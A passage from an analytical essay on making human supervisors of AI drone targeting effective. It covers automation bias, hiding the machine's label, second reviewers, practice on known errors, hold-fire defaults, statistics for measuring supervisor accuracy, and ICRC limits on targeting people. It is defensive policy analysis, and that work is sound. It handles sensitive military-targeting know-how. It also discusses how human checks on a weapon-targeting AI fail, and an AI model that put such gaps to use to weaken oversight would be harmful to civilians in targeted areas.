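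Somebody would have to set the limit, and so decide how many wrongful attacks to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that governments have not agreed on tolerable risks for AI systems, and argues that acceptable levels of harm to human life need democratic deliberation. But the people most exposed to such a weapon live where it operates and can seldom vote in the country that launches it.

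## Ways to make the supervisor's check effective

An army that keeps a supervisor can change what the supervisor sees, the order in which they see it, and what happens when they hesitate. Doctors and psychologists have tested some of these changes, mostly on medical scans. Nobody appears to have published a test of them on soldiers checking a machine's identifications in drone video.

### Judging before seeing the label

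The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's answer at first. The supervisor watches an unmarked clip, records what they see ("man, long object, can't tell what"), and only then learns that the software reported a rifle. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that interrupt the automatic acceptance of advice. According to a summary of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these techniques reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment where 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three of the techniques failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

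People who answer before seeing the machine's advice can still change their minds, as Holbrook's participants usually did when the robot disagreed. An army therefore also needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to someone else. The West Point cadets also answered first, but Kahn and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so their results don't show how much the order helped.

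If supervisors may change their own answers, they should record why. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a classification, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Others can check a reason such as "the box drew my attention to the barrel", but not one such as "the machine is usually right".

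Recording the identification separately from the decision to attack also helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees sometimes classified a breast scan correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, but in 19.4 per cent of those cases they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A supervisor might likewise record that they can't see a weapon and still approve the attack.

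A supervisor who sees only people the machine has flagged already knows how the machine labelled them, so to hide the label, the army would have to mix in clips of people the machine did not flag. With one such clip for every flag, and 30 seconds for each clip, reviewing 189 flags would take a little over three hours instead of about an hour and a half. The supervisor might also notice some targets the machine had missed.

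### Showing the footage and the evidence against

A supervisor who gets a label and a short clip may never see the facts that contradict the label. The system could also show the unmarked video from before the detection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, called Evaluative AI, in which the software gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. For the figure by the convoy's road, it might list the long object and the nearby road under "fighter", and the sheep and ten minutes of digging under "farmer", with a clip for each.

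*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This favours showing the supervisor a close-up of the object rather than a paragraph of reasons. It also suggests that no display will help much if a person's face is only ten pixels wide in the image.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put the relevant video frames inside the drone's explanation so that operators would not have to search for them. A few participants then looked at those frames instead of the live video, which is risky if the software chose the frames. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 per cent of the online workers said they had watched both videos. Supervisors therefore need enough time to watch the raw footage, as well as access to it.

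The software that mistook a crutch for a rifle may also be poor at finding evidence against that identification, since it can't report what it failed to detect, such as sheep. A person assigned to argue against the identification, like the red team that the investigator of the Kabul strike recommended, could look for what the software missed, but this would require more staff and time.

### A second reviewer

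A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's lapses if they see neither the machine's answer nor the first reviewer's. The second reviewer also needs the power to stop the attack. The screeners watching the Uruzgan convoy saw children, but could only pass comments to a crew that doubted them.

In breast screening, two radiologists may read each scan, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists replacing one of them with AI among the ways hospitals could use it. A targeting cell could copy this by treating the machine as the first reader and hiding its answer from a human second reader, but then only one person would check each identification.

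Adding a second human reviewer means paying more wages and rejecting more lawful targets, because each reviewer rejects some true flags. Suppose the careful supervisor who let through about 20 wrong attacks had an equally good colleague whose errors were independent, and both had to approve each attack. Wrong attacks would fall from 20 to four, but approvals of lawful targets would also fall, from 81 to 73. Hospitals can measure how far two readers' mistakes overlap because a later biopsy often shows which reader was right. An army may be unable to measure this overlap because it may never learn which reviewer was right.

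An army might save staff by sending the second reviewer only the doubtful cases. The screening paper warns that a radiologist whose list contains an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift the threshold for reporting one. A reviewer who sees only doubtful targets could do the same, so the army should measure that person's accuracy on the cases they will get.

### Practice on known errors

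Supervisors can practise on clips for which the trainers know the correct answers, including some that the machine has labelled wrongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar test in radiology, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

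| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment didn't test whether practising on known errors makes people better at catching them. Experience gave partial protection in that experiment and more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

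These results may transfer poorly to drone video. Radiologists study still images that they have trained for years to read, whereas no amount of training will let a supervisor see from the air which side a stranger is on. Live ultrasound scanning is closer to a supervisor's work than reading a mammogram is, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet tested deliberately wrong advice during such scans.

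The practice errors must resemble the machine's real ones. If every wrong label is on a man with a ladder, supervisors will do well but learn little about judging civilians who look like fighters. Some clips should test for omissions, such as a correctly labelled armed man with an unmarked child behind him. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure whether people catch such omissions, because their participants had no chance to correct something the adviser hadn't mentioned. Making realistic clips takes staged scenes or careful investigation. Inserting them into live operations would test supervisors without their knowledge, but someone might act on a planted target, so exercises are safer.

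### Minimum viewing times and limits on cases

A forced delay is meant to prevent reflexive approval. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had rated their trust in an AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. The pause reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate. People with low trust saw a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before they saw its recommendation, but this didn't help. Delay may therefore be most useful for supervisors who trust the machine too much, though it can't ensure that they examine the image.

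An attentive supervisor has only ten seconds for judgement in a fifteen-second veto window, so this remedy needs either a longer window or approval before firing. It also needs enough staff. US Army leaders hope a unit can make 1,000 decisions an hour. If each decision takes at least 30 seconds of one person's attention, the unit would need at least nine people doing nothing else.

There is little evidence for a daily limit on cases, and the passport officers' mistakes suggest that a modest workload doesn't guarantee accuracy. A limit on simultaneous alerts has better support. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, the median workload score was 66 to 73 when one drone reported an event, and about 85 when two drones reported events and one report was wrong.

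### A last look, and no attack when in doubt

A second look just before firing is meant to catch changes since the target was approved. No experiment appears to have measured how many mistakes it catches, so the case for it rests on incidents such as the Kabul strike, in which the team missed a child. The army could assign this check to someone who didn't approve the target, and so has less reason to expect the same scene, and ask that person only what has changed. The person would need a wide view of the area, a live link, and enough time for a command to reach the weapon.

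A default of no attack prevents the error in Trabucco's story, where the drone treated silence as permission. The supervisor would have a third button, "unsure", and the weapon would hold fire if they pressed it or pressed nothing. But people often don't know when they should be unsure. The viewers who were guessing at tiny faces felt fairly certain. The weapon should also hold fire when it detects a reason for doubt, such as too few pixels or a broken track.

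Holding fire can get soldiers killed, and a crew facing an incoming missile would need an exception. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. Supervisors might therefore press "unsure" too readily, so the army should count the attacks that followed an "unsure" response as well as those it avoided.

### Measuring whether the check does anything

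An army needs three figures for each supervisor: the share of wrong identifications they catch, the share of correct ones they reject, and the time they take per case. The first means little without the second, because a supervisor who rejects everything catches every error. If the two shares are equal, the supervisor can't tell correct identifications from wrong ones, and the same number of random rejections would work as well. The time per case measures the delay the check adds, and a supervisor who takes two seconds can't have examined much.

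Armies can more easily count how often supervisors say no, but that number is ambiguous. Let *p* be the share of the machine's flags that are wrong, *C* the share of wrong flags the supervisor catches, and *W* the share of right flags they wrongly reject. The overall rejection rate is

*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

The table shows two invented units that each review 1,000 flags.

| | Accurate machine, attentive supervisor | Poor machine, inattentive supervisor |
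|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong flags caught | 32 (80%) | 40 (10%) |
| Right flags wrongly rejected | 19 (2%) | 12 (2%) |
| Overall rejection rate | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Wrong flags approved | 8 | 360 |

From the rejection rates alone, a commander couldn't tell the units apart. Fifty test cases with known wrong labels would separate them at once, because the attentive supervisor would catch about 40 and the inattentive one about five. If the test also includes known right labels, to measure *W*, the commander can estimate the machine's error rate in the field:

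*p* = (rejection rate − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

For the second unit, this gives 0.032 / 0.08, or 40 per cent. When the supervisor is poor, a small change in *C* can alter the estimate greatly. If the test had given a *C* of 6 per cent instead of 10, the result would have been 80 per cent. The estimate also assumes that supervisors do as well on real flags as on test cases.

A test with 50 wrong labels gives only a rough score. A supervisor who catches 40 of them probably has a true detection rate between 67 and 89 per cent. The score may also be too high if wrong labels are far more common in the test than in real work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If trainers make one practice case in 100 a known error and a supervisor reviews 200 cases a day, collecting 50 results would take 25 days.

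### Giving the machine easier targets

States could restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are easier to identify, rather than improve the check. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits of this kind, which would also keep the weapons away from civilians. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked the Geneva expert group to add two of these limits to its draft: a ban on targeting people and a restriction to objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots also wants a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because developers can reduce but not eliminate a system's bias against particular groups.

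Under the proposal, supervisors would no longer have to judge whether a stranger seen from the air is a fighter, which is the judgement they make worst. They would still have to notice if the machine had mistaken a lorry for a launcher, or if a civilian had entered the area. Video is weak evidence that nobody is there, so the army would do better to rely on a fence or the open sea to keep civilians away than on a supervisor seeing no one.

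According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons this way. The weapons usually target missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Excluding people as targets also has a precedent. Many states first restricted and later banned anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, though the United States and Russia never joined the ban.

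Much of the opposition, including from Russia and the United States, is to binding rules in general. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye rejects any use of the expert group's work as a basis for a binding instrument, but doesn't object to these particular limits. Supporters of certification object more specifically that the ban would forbid a machine to identify people even where it had proved more accurate than a human crew. The ban would also prevent an army whose drones lose contact near the front from using them against infantry or ordinary lorries.

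The distinction between objects and people as targets is useful for identification, because a tank stays a military object whatever its crew does, while a soldier outside it becomes protected by surrendering. The line can still look arbitrary, since a weapon that may attack the tank but not the soldier beside it will kill the crew inside. The crew may want to surrender too, and a weapon that recognises only tanks won't detect that.

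The limits may also not cover targets that a person formally approves. The definition the expert group adopted in September, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), still depends on whether a system can act "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If an army avoided a ban on targeting people by adding a supervisor, a farmer's safety would depend on how many wrong flags that supervisor caught.
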